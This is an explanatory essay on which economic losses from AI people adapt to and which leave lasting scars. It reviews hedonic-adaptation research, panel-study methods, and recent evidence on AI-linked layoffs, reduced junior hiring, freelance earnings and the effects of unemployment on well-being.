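# Which economic losses from AI people adapt to, and which leave lasting harm

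## What counts as adapting to a loss and what counts as a scar

A person adapts to an economic loss when their well-being returns towards its earlier level while the loss continues. Psychologists and economists have studied adaptation since the early 1970s, at first as a general question about happiness and later with surveys that follow people through unemployment, illness and divorce. The subject now has a practical use because artificial intelligence (AI) can do a good part of the work that people do for pay, and some of those people will lose a job, an income or a profession. How bad that is for them depends on the size of the loss and how long the harm lasts. Almost all the evidence about duration comes from earlier kinds of loss, such as plant closures and ordinary layoffs, and not from AI.

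Ruth and Tomas are invented claims handlers whose insurer abolishes both their positions on the same day and gives the work to an AI system. This is a displacement, the loss of a job because the employer closes, cuts staff or abolishes the position. In a survey before the displacement, both rated their life satisfaction, meaning how satisfied they were with their life as a whole, at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three years later, Ruth's rating is back at 8 and Tomas's is 6.

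If Ruth is still out of work and has got used to it, she has adapted to unemployment. If she answers 8 because she found another job, she has recovered, moving back towards her earlier level because the loss has ended. The two look identical on a chart of her answers, but only recovery requires a job for her to find.

Suppose Tomas has also found work, at his old salary, but is less satisfied than he would have been if he had never lost his job. That shortfall is a well-being scar. An earnings scar is pay that stays below that of comparable workers years after a job loss. Ruth's new job pays a fifth less than her old one, so she has only an earnings scar, while Tomas has only a well-being scar. Ruth has recovered from unemployment, which ended, and adapted to lower pay, which continues. A claim that people adapt should therefore specify what they adapt to.

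People can adapt to lower pay because they judge it partly against the pay they are used to, and that standard can change. But a job also gives people things other than pay, and the next job may not replace them. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of evidence on people without paid work, reports that unemployment does harm beyond the fall in income. Tomas may miss his old colleagues or his old standing, or he may be expecting another layoff.

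People return, or fail to return, to a baseline, which is the life satisfaction they would have had without the loss. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from the person's own earlier answers and from similar people who did not suffer the loss. If other claims handlers of Tomas's age fell from 8 to 7.5 over the same three years, his shortfall is 1.5 points, not 2.

### The hedonic treadmill and what replaced it

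Many psychologists of the 1970s would have expected Tomas to adapt. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces that expectation to Helson's work on perception in the 1940s. Helson argued that how heavy a box feels depends on the boxes a person has lifted before. In 1971 Brickman and Campbell applied the idea to pleasure and pain. They argued that a raise or a pay cut affects people's happiness only until the new salary becomes their standard, and then they return to neutral. They called this the hedonic treadmill. On their account, policies that improve people's circumstances do nothing for happiness in the long run. By the same logic, most losses would need no lasting remedy.

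Frederick and Loewenstein later wrote the mechanism down as an equation:

ALₜ = a·Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·ALₜ₋₁

X is a person's circumstance in a given year, such as monthly pay, and AL, the adaptation level, is the amount the person is used to. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between them that closes each year. Suppose pay falls from 3,000 to 2,000 and a is one half. In the first year the person is still used to 3,000 and feels a gap of 1,000. The next year they are used to 2,500 and the gap is 500, then 250, then 125. Frederick and Loewenstein added a second term, so that the feeling a circumstance produces is c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ), where c is whatever is good or bad about the circumstance regardless of habit. If unemployment has a negative c, someone can get entirely used to a smaller income and still never return to baseline. Even in adaptation theory, then, people adapt fully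 only when c is zero.

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than the controls but still rated themselves above the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence of adaptation, though many readers took it as such. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that the researchers had no record of how happy anyone had been beforehand, and that samples this small would hide all but large differences. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) used the original figures to recalculate the gap between accident victims and controls and found it was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider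 large. The victims' ratings are also little evidence of adaptation because most people in most countries rate themselves above the midpoint.

The phrase "set point" dates from 1996, when Lykken and Tellegen estimated from twin data that 80% of the stable part of well-being is heritable. They wondered whether "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". But their estimate covers only the stable part, so it cannot show that well-being as a whole does not change.

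Long-running surveys of the same people changed most psychologists' minds. Fujita and Diener compared Germans' average life satisfaction over the first five and last five years of a 17-year period and found that 24% had shifted significantly. Lucas followed people for about seven years before and seven years after the onset of a disability and saw very little adaptation. Those whom the authorities had certified as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their own earlier level. Diener and colleagues used such results to revise the theory, proposing that people's baselines are positive rather than neutral, differ from person to person, and shift for some people after some events. The old theory was right that much of well-being is stable. A meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite attributes 52% of the differences in life satisfaction to stable influences, compared with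 83% for personality traits. But researchers can no longer assume that people will adapt to a particular loss, so they have to check each kind of loss separately.

### How a panel study detects adaptation

A panel study is a survey that questions the same people again and again over years. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a large sample about life satisfaction every year since 1984. In 2008 Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used its first twenty waves to follow West Germans before and after six events, among them layoff and entry into unemployment. The data end in 2003, so none of this concerns AI. Their equation for unemployment, in slightly simpler notation, is:

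Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·Xᵢₜ + h₀·U0ᵢₜ + h₁·U1ᵢₜ + h₂·U2ᵢₜ + h₃·U3ᵢₜ + h₄·U4ᵢₜ + h₅·U5ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

S is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. The term aᵢ is specific to that person and covers everything about them that stays the same, such as a sunny temperament or a habit of never answering above 7, so the equation compares people with themselves at other times. X stands for other circumstances such as income, health, marriage and whether the person has a job, and e is the part of the answer that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. U0 equals 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, U1 is defined the same way for one to two years, and so on up to U5 for five years or more.

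The coefficients h₀ to h₅ give the shortfall at each stage. If nobody adapts, all six are roughly the same negative number. If people adapt, the later ones are closer to zero, and if they adapt completely, the later ones are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coefficients of −0.8, −0.4 and 0 would mean that people get over the loss in two years.

Estimates of adaptation depend heavily on which people are covered by the indicator variables for years since job loss. Clark and colleagues applied these variables only to people who were still unemployed. Anyone who had found work counted as employed, and the control variables captured the jump in satisfaction on finding the job, so the indicators isolated adaptation. Counting the years since job loss whatever the person is doing now mixes adaptation with recovery and shows more of a rebound. To look for a scar, a researcher applies the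 indicators to people who have since found work and checks whether the coefficients are still below zero.

Clark and colleagues also estimated changes in satisfaction one to four years before the event. Economists call the estimates for these years leads and those for later years lags. For men who lost a job through a layoff, satisfaction was already down 0.14 points one to two years ahead and 0.16 in the final year before it. It was down 0.25 in the year after the layoff and 0.20 in the year after that, and from then on the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero. Using the last answer before the layoff as the baseline would show a drop of about 0.09 points and miss most of the damage.

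Clark and colleagues concluded that people adapt fully to five of the six events, including layoff but not unemployment. But their equation held income and current employment constant, so it compared laid-off workers with people of the same income and job status. The finding therefore leaves out the effects of the joblessness and lower pay that often follow a layoff, and it would be a serious misreading to conclude that people get over layoffs in two years. They got similar results when they re-ran the analysis without income and health, but they still controlled for employment status.

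How long adaptation takes is also uncertain. Lucas and colleagues used the same German panel to study widowhood and found that people took about eight years to mostly recover. Clark and colleagues used a different statistical model and found that the effect had largely gone after two. Estimates for later years also rest on few people. Clark and colleagues had 1,089 observations of men in their first year of unemployment but only 39 of men in their fifth, and those 39 are unlikely to be typical of everyone who lost a job.

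Comparing people only with their own past also misses how they would have changed without the event, which Luhmann and Intelisano illustrate with marriage. Newlyweds drift back to the satisfaction they reported before the wedding, which looks like complete adaptation. But when Yap, Anusic and Lucas matched them with similar people who had stayed single, they found that the singles' satisfaction had declined over the same years, leaving the married people permanently more satisfied by comparison. Comparing people only with their own past can likewise overstate or understate the lasting harm of a loss, so the better studies add a matched group of people who did not suffer it.

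### Adding a loss up over time

One way to compare a deep loss that passes with a shallow one that stays is to multiply the shortfall by the years it lasts, which gives a total in point-years. In an invented example, losing one point of life satisfaction for one year is 1 point-year, and losing a tenth of a point for thirty years is 3. A shortfall that starts at one point and halves every year adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which approaches 2. The largest total comes from the loss that a person would hardly notice in any given year.

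By the same calculation, each man laid off in the German data lost about three quarters of a point-year, apart from the effects of joblessness and income. About two fifths of that loss came before the layoff.

Small lasting losses are also the hardest for studies to detect. For women, the coefficient on a layoff five or more years in the past was 0.001, but its standard error was 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.11. That result is consistent with complete adaptation, but also with a permanent loss of a tenth of a point, which would add up to three times the loss from a one-point drop lasting a year. The men's estimate is high enough to rule out a permanent loss of that size.

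Point-years also involve a value judgement. They count a loss of a tenth of a point for each of ten people as equal to a full-point loss for one, so someone who thinks deep misery deserves extra weight would add up the losses differently.

### Satisfaction, mood, purpose and mental health

Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, which need not match their mood on a given day. Chan and colleagues distinguish it from daily mood, a sense of purpose, and mental health. Researchers measure daily mood by asking people what they felt recently or during each part of the previous day. They measure mental health with screening questionnaires for distress or diagnoses of conditions such as depression.

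Life satisfaction, mood and sense of purpose can change differently after the same event. Some research that Chan and colleagues review found that unemployed people's average mood is about the same as that of people in work, even though they are markedly less satisfied with their lives. The proposed explanation is that many people do not enjoy working and the unemployed spend those hours on leisure. Retirees report high satisfaction on the whole but a small loss of purpose. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight family and work events, and found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on their mood.

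Tomas could therefore be cheerful most evenings and still have a scar. Few long-running studies have tracked mood, so most of what researchers know about adaptation concerns life satisfaction, and a finding on one measure may not hold for the others.

### When the scale itself moves

People rate their life satisfaction with a number, and what they mean by a given number may change. Suppose Tomas answers 6 two years in a row, but when the interviewer asks him to compare the years, he says he has become less satisfied. Either his memory is wrong or he now gives a 6 to a lower level of satisfaction. If people who lose a job gradually lower their standard for a 6 or a 7, their reported satisfaction will recover even though they feel no better, so some of what looks like adaptation would be a change in how they use the scale.

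Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used this kind of remembered change to test British panel data. Circumstances usually shifted how people used the satisfaction scale in the same direction as they shifted satisfaction itself, and unemployment and widowhood appeared to have particularly strong effects. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, likewise argue that people regularly reinterpret such scales as the world around them changes, and they use remembered well-being to correct for it. That correction is only as good as people's memories. But the doubt about whether ratings are comparable over time is strongest for job loss, the kind of event that matters here, and I don't see a way to dismiss it.

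If people judge their lives by lower standards after losing a job, their reported wellbeing can return to baseline without a full recovery. A lasting shortfall is therefore stronger evidence of a scar than a return to baseline is of adaptation, because the shortfall appears even though lower standards would raise people's ratings.

Averaging answers, or adding up point-years, also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that the distance from 8 to 7 is the same as the distance from 4 to 3. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, scored unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value it could take. Zero means equal steps, and one means that a single step spans the whole range of feeling. In their experiments, most people used scales almost evenly. They then reproduced 73 published papers on well-being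 and worked out how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn each result. About a quarter of the results change sign under some plausible degree of unevenness, and precise estimates are much less likely to do so than imprecise ones.

The direction of the effects of unemployment and income on life satisfaction is fairly robust, but the ratio between the two effects is not. The claim that unemployment lowers life satisfaction is therefore well supported, while the claim that it is as bad as losing a given number of euros a month is much less certain. Totals in point-years call for the same caution wherever they compare people at different parts of the scale.

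### Whether unhappy people lose their jobs first

People with lower well-being are more likely to become unemployed, so a one-time survey would find the unemployed less happy even if losing a job did no harm. The personal baseline aᵢ in the panel equation deals with the simplest version of this problem, since someone who has always answered 5 has a baseline of 5.

The panel equation can give the wrong answer when a worker's unhappiness is new. Say Tomas's marriage breaks down, his work suffers and his manager dismisses him. His satisfaction fell before the job loss and helped to cause it, but the equation would count the damage from the marriage as damage from unemployment. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes a related objection from Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew, that a worker who has come to dislike a job may leave it by choice. The leads, which are the estimates for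 the years before a layoff, are hard to interpret for the same reason. A dip in satisfaction in the year before a layoff could be fear of the layoff or one of its causes.

Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew studied people who became unemployed because their company closed. A closure affects satisfied and dissatisfied employees alike, and isn't caused by any one employee's mood. This makes job loss a much more credible cause of any later drop in satisfaction, and means that an earlier drop more plausibly reflects anticipation. Chan and colleagues regard studies of plant closures and mass layoffs as strong evidence that unemployment itself does harm. The layoff results of Clark and colleagues are weaker evidence, because the German panel did not fully separate closures from individual dismissals until 2001, so they had to group the two.

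Studies of closures have their own problems. Workers who see a closure coming may leave early, and when a town loses its main employer, its residents suffer from more than their own job loss. Closures also resemble only some job losses from AI. An employer that hands a whole department's work to an AI system comes close to a closure, but if it keeps half the department and chooses who goes, a study of those workers would again have to deal with selection.

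## The losses AI has caused so far

The insurer that laid off Ruth and Tomas could have saved the same money in other ways. It could have hired no trainees for a few years and let the department shrink as people retired, dropped the freelancer who translated its letters, or kept every claims handler but had them just click "approve" on the AI system's decisions. Any of these would probably have made the remaining staff worry about their own jobs. AI can deprive people of a job, a first job, freelance income, the skilled part of their work or their sense of security, and layoff counts leave out most of these losses. The best evidence so far concerns layoffs and junior hiring, and nearly all of it is American.

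### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The total since 2023, when Challenger began to count AI separately, is 214,218. Economists at Goldman Sachs keep their own tally, which had reached 208,000 by October (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

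The monthly figures vary widely, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI's ability to do office work did not fall that much over the summer, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large employers announce cuts and what reason they give. Some announcements are also plans for later years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so some of the workers counted in such figures may keep their jobs for years. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, named insurers and makers of consumer goods among the companies now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

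The reason a company gives for layoffs is weak evidence because companies have something to gain from blaming AI. Investors keep asking executives how they will use AI to cut costs, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out in a review that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for a layoff than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger has said that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI takes over the work. A worker laid off to fund a data centre lost the job because of the AI boom, but AI did not replace them. The count can also be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

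A survey of workers gives a very different number. In summer 2026 YouGov asked 1,250 American workers, on behalf of Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That 3% is fewer than forty people, but the same share of roughly 160 million American workers would be almost 5 million. This is about two thirds of the number displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025, which is hard to believe. Laid-off workers, like their employers, may be too quick to blame AI.

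Some employers have reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went back to recruiting people for customer service after relying heavily on chatbots, and Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers when its AI quality-control tools fell short. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) cites a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half in which 32% of hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. However, the reinstated positions may have gone to other people, which would not help the workers who lost them.

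Hong also cites a survey by SHL, a company that sells staff assessments. In it, 19% of American respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That can't be true of American workers in general if only 3% have lost a job to AI. Both firms also earn money when companies hire carefully. Rehiring clearly happens, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often. For a worker who does return, the displacement was short, but it may still have left a well-being scar. Among the returning workers SHL surveyed, 42% said they would require a written guarantee of job security.

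### What happened to the people who lost these jobs

Every two years the US Labor Department asks workers displaced in the previous three years what happened to them next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million were displaced from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The survey has no question about AI, so it would record Ruth and Tomas as people whose positions were abolished, along with everyone whose department closed in an ordinary reorganisation. Over the same three years, Challenger counted about 72,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI, equal to about 1% of all the displaced.

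The most detailed results cover the 3.3 million people who had held the lost job for at least three years. In January 2026, 66% of them were working again, 18% were unemployed and 16% had stopped looking or retired. Those shares had hardly changed in two years. Among those aged 25 to 54, 73% had found work, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64. But of those who went from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. Part of that drop may be because unusually fast pay growth from 2021 to 2023 had made it easier for people in the previous survey to match their old salaries.

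Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used this survey to compare people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations with other displaced workers. The sample included more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people who had lost a job in an exposed occupation since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger workers took about three weeks longer. Mei considers these effects similar in size to those the bank found earlier in its research on four decades of workers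 who lost jobs to technology.

These early figures are the first on how people fare after losing a job that AI might have taken. "AI-displaced" here means displaced from an exposed occupation, whatever the cause. A copywriter whose agency lost its biggest client would count, and a general slump in office hiring would produce the same pattern without AI. The interviews took place in January 2026, so few people who lost a job in 2025 had been out of work for a full year, and the twelve-month figure must be based on a small group or a projection. Two thirds of the cuts in Challenger's AI count came after the survey. The Labor Department's own breakdown shows no such gap between broad occupational groups. Displaced sales and office workers, many of them in exposed jobs, were back at work about as often as displaced factory and transport workers (69% and 65%).

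If Mei's estimates hold up, the extra month matters less than the 10 percentage points. Suppose unemployment lowers someone's life satisfaction by a full point. After a month they have lost a twelfth of a point-year, but someone still out of work after a year has lost a whole point-year and is still losing more. How many people end up in that position depends on hiring, which is weak. Unemployment was only 4% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Such a market protects people who have jobs but makes it harder for people who have lost one to recover.

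### Junior jobs that employers never offer

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people who did not already have a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the AI model GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks, and track employment by age.

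The study found no widespread displacement across all ages. Employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with young workers' employment in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

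This gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from dismissals. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also find that the declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and that base pay has hardly changed. Young workers are losing ground in occupations that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers are gaining in those that rely on practice. A trainee claims handler mostly knows what is in the manual, which an AI system can also use, while an experienced handler like Ruth knows which roofers pad their invoices.

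The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other ones, so it is not the share whom AI has put out of work. If there were 100 young people in each group and ten who would have become claims handlers became electricians instead, the groups would be 90 and 110. The gap would be 18%, though everyone would have a job. The actual figures partly fit this example, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. But employment in older groups grew over the same period, by 11% among 35-to-40-year-olds, so changes of occupation cannot explain the whole gap.

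Graduates taking jobs outside their field may also explain why unemployment figures look less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that rate had not risen significantly either. The survey counts graduates who took a job outside their field as employed, while in the Stanford figures they are missing from exposed occupations.

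Jobs that were never offered are also hard to study with the methods economists use for layoffs. The Labor Department's survey leaves out the people who would have been hired, because they had no job to lose. A panel study can't compare their answers before and after the loss, because the loss has no date, and a young person may not know that the job would have existed.

### Freelance and creative work

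Layoff and payroll records also miss freelancers, such as a translator whose clients stop writing. But online marketplaces record every contract, so some of the earliest evidence of harm from generative AI comes from freelancers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed freelancers on the marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Those in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they would have otherwise. Good past ratings did not protect them. These effects are small, but they date from the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker.

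Among artists, by contrast, earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI followed about the same trend between 2017 and 2024 as earnings in the others, according to Gallup researcher Makridis in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. Exposure scores ranged from 0.70 for composers and music directors to 0.04 for dancers. In Census data, which include freelancers, exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain faded in 2024. Employment growth was weaker in some exposed occupations in 2023.

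Those averages cover only people who still call themselves artists, so an illustrator who gave up and took an office job no longer lowers them. Hours also rose more clearly than earnings, which could mean less pay per hour. The data are decent evidence that creative incomes did not collapse in the first two years after ChatGPT, but they end in 2024, so we can infer little from them about 2026.

### Why exposure does not prove cause

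Both Mei's findings and the Stanford gap depend on comparing exposed occupations with others, which also differ in other ways. Brookings lists several other possible explanations, including over-hiring during the pandemic, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour. Measures of exposure also give different rankings, with several clerical occupations ranking high on what AI could do and low on how much their workers use it.

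Rising interest rates are the most serious rival explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose work Brookings reviews, found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and think rising rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before generative AI, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

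Other researchers have found mixed support. Using Census Bureau data, Tucker found a 12.4% decline in employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries, and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Young workers in these occupations also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. AI probably explains part of the Stanford gap, since the losses are concentrated where people use it to automate work, but nobody has reliably estimated how much.

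### How large an effect the null results leave room for

Most studies that compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear difference. Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale found none, and neither did a separate study by Chandar, one of the Stanford group. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect such studies could have missed. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tries to estimate this.

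Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. At that rate, workers in an occupation who spend a tenth of their time using AI would save 3.6% of their hours. If employers cut staff in proportion to the hours saved, employment in that occupation would fall by about 3.6%. Meng and Chen treat this as their worst case and ask whether the null results rule it out.

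The studies that find no effect of AI on jobs don't rule out the worst case for an occupation like this one, a 3.5% fall in employment. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, its confidence interval excluded only falls of more than about 3.9%. For Chandar's comparison the limit was 4.5%. If employers across the economy had converted all the reported savings into job cuts, they would have eliminated 1.4% to 2.2% of jobs, or 2 to 3.5 million in the United States. The studies are compatible with losses of that size and with none at all. Goldman estimates a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries, less than a tenth of a per cent of employment a year, which is far too small for these studies to detect.

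Meng and Chen acknowledge weaknesses in their calculation. It assumes that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way, and they made several of their choices after seeing the results. The real outcome could also be worse than their worst case, which counts only the hours that workers say they spend using AI. It leaves out, for example, a system that settles insurance claims on its own, with no claims handler left to report the time saved.

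## Unemployment while it lasts

Economists and psychologists have followed unemployed people for decades. In most of their studies, people who stay unemployed remain less satisfied with their lives and adapt little or not at all. None of these studies covers job loss caused by AI, but if a claims handler is still out of work a year after an AI system took over her department, her days are probably much like those of someone whose factory closed in 1990.

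### Year by year in Germany and Britain

In the German panel, Clark and colleagues observed 1,087 men and 1,019 women becoming unemployed between 1984 and 2003. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2012) applied the same approach to a British panel from 1991 to 2008. The table gives both studies' estimates of how much unemployment lowers life satisfaction at each stage for people still out of work. The German scale runs from 0 to 10 and the British one from 1 to 7, so one point is a larger share of the British scale.

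| Time out of work | German men | German women | British men | British women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.20 (2 years or more) |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 | −0.27 | |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.64 | |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 | −1.00 | |

The German men's figures show no steady trend. In the same data, widowers were 1.0 points below their baseline in the first year after their wife's death and 0.2 below it in the second. Losing a spouse hurt more at first, but by the second year the unemployed men were much further below their baseline than the widowers.

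The German figures also understate how much worse unemployment is than having a job, because Clark and colleagues measured it against being outside the labour force, such as being a student. Men were 0.23 points more satisfied in work than outside the labour force, so the gap between having a job and being unemployed was about one point in the first year of unemployment. Women were only 0.02 points more satisfied in work, so their gap was about 0.55 points.

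German women show some adaptation after four years, but the estimates for those years rest on 27 and 33 observations. Some people recorded as unemployed for five years may have had jobs in between, so Clark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only unbroken spells. Men still did not adapt, and women again adapted after four years.

The British study by Clark and Georgellis fixed a flaw in the German study by Clark and colleagues, which had estimated the years before unemployment and the years during it in separate equations. The comparison years for the unemployed therefore included the run-up to the job loss, when many people were already unhappy, so a return to "zero" could mean a return to that lower level. Clark and Georgellis put all the years in one equation and still found no adaptation to unemployment. They also tested whether the later estimates differed from the first-year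 one, to avoid mistaking an imprecise estimate for adaptation.

Even so, the British survey has little data on long spells of unemployment. It had 657 observations of men in their first year of unemployment, 73 in their third and 15 in their fifth, and fewer than forty of women unemployed for two years or more. On a 12-item mental health questionnaire, men's shortfall disappeared in the third and fourth years and then returned larger than in any earlier year, which looks like noise. The evidence that people do not adapt is good for the first two years in Britain and perhaps the first four in Germany. Clark and Georgellis also cite an eleven-year Korean panel in which Rudolf and Kang found little sign of adaptation among men and too few unemployed women to tell.

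Booker and Sacker reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same British survey. They found that men and women tended to return to their earlier level of well-being. But they examined people's job status both before and after unemployment, so this result may reflect recovery after unemployment more than adaptation to it.

People who find work quickly also drop out of the later rows of the table. Comparing the same people over time can't show how those who found work would have felt after three more years without it. Clark and Georgellis acknowledge that the people who mind unemployment most may leave it fastest, and they can't tell whether those people would have adapted.

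### The dismissal fades and the joblessness does not

People who are laid off often become unemployed too, but in the German data the effect of the layoff itself wears off, while the effect of being without a job day after day does not. The layoff estimate leaves out joblessness and lower pay, so it reflects things like shock and injured pride, which fade.

Men lose about three quarters of a point-year in total from a layoff itself, and about one point-year for each year they are unemployed. After roughly nine months without work, a man has lost as much from unemployment as he ever will from the layoff, and the loss from unemployment keeps growing. A man who stays out of work for five years loses about 4.8 point-years. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate equations, and five-year spells are rare.

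Suppose Ruth and Tomas lose their jobs to the same AI system. If Ruth is back at work within a month, most of what she suffers will pass, apart from any lower pay or lasting harm. If Tomas is still looking for work two years later, having got over the dismissal will not help him much, because he is still unemployed.

### How large the effect is across studies

Two panels could be unusual, but *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies, published between 1990 and 2020, that followed people in developed countries over time. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

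Unemployed people scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than employed people on overall well-being, 0.25 lower on life satisfaction and 0.22 lower on mental health. In a few studies that tracked the same people as they became unemployed, life satisfaction fell by 0.28 standard deviations. That is about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, given a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for men in the German panel.

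That is only half of the one-point gap for German men. One reason is that some of the studies measured unemployment at one interview and well-being at a later one, by which time some people had presumably found work. Gedikli and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies around this average, from −0.69 to about zero in most settings.

Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 studies and found that unemployed people had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress, by 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.30). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Paul and Moser's much-cited 2009 meta-analysis put the difference in distress at 0.54 before correction for measurement error, but that figure came mostly from comparing different people at a single moment. When Paul and Moser looked only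 at people who became unemployed during a study, they also got 0.19. The rest of the 0.54 gap is probably there because unhappy people are more likely to be out of work in the first place.

Gedikli and colleagues found that causation runs both ways. Low well-being at one interview predicted unemployment at the next somewhat better than unemployment predicted low well-being. They suggest a spiral in which job hunting uses up money, energy and confidence, which makes the next application weaker. But the time between interviews varied widely across the studies, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

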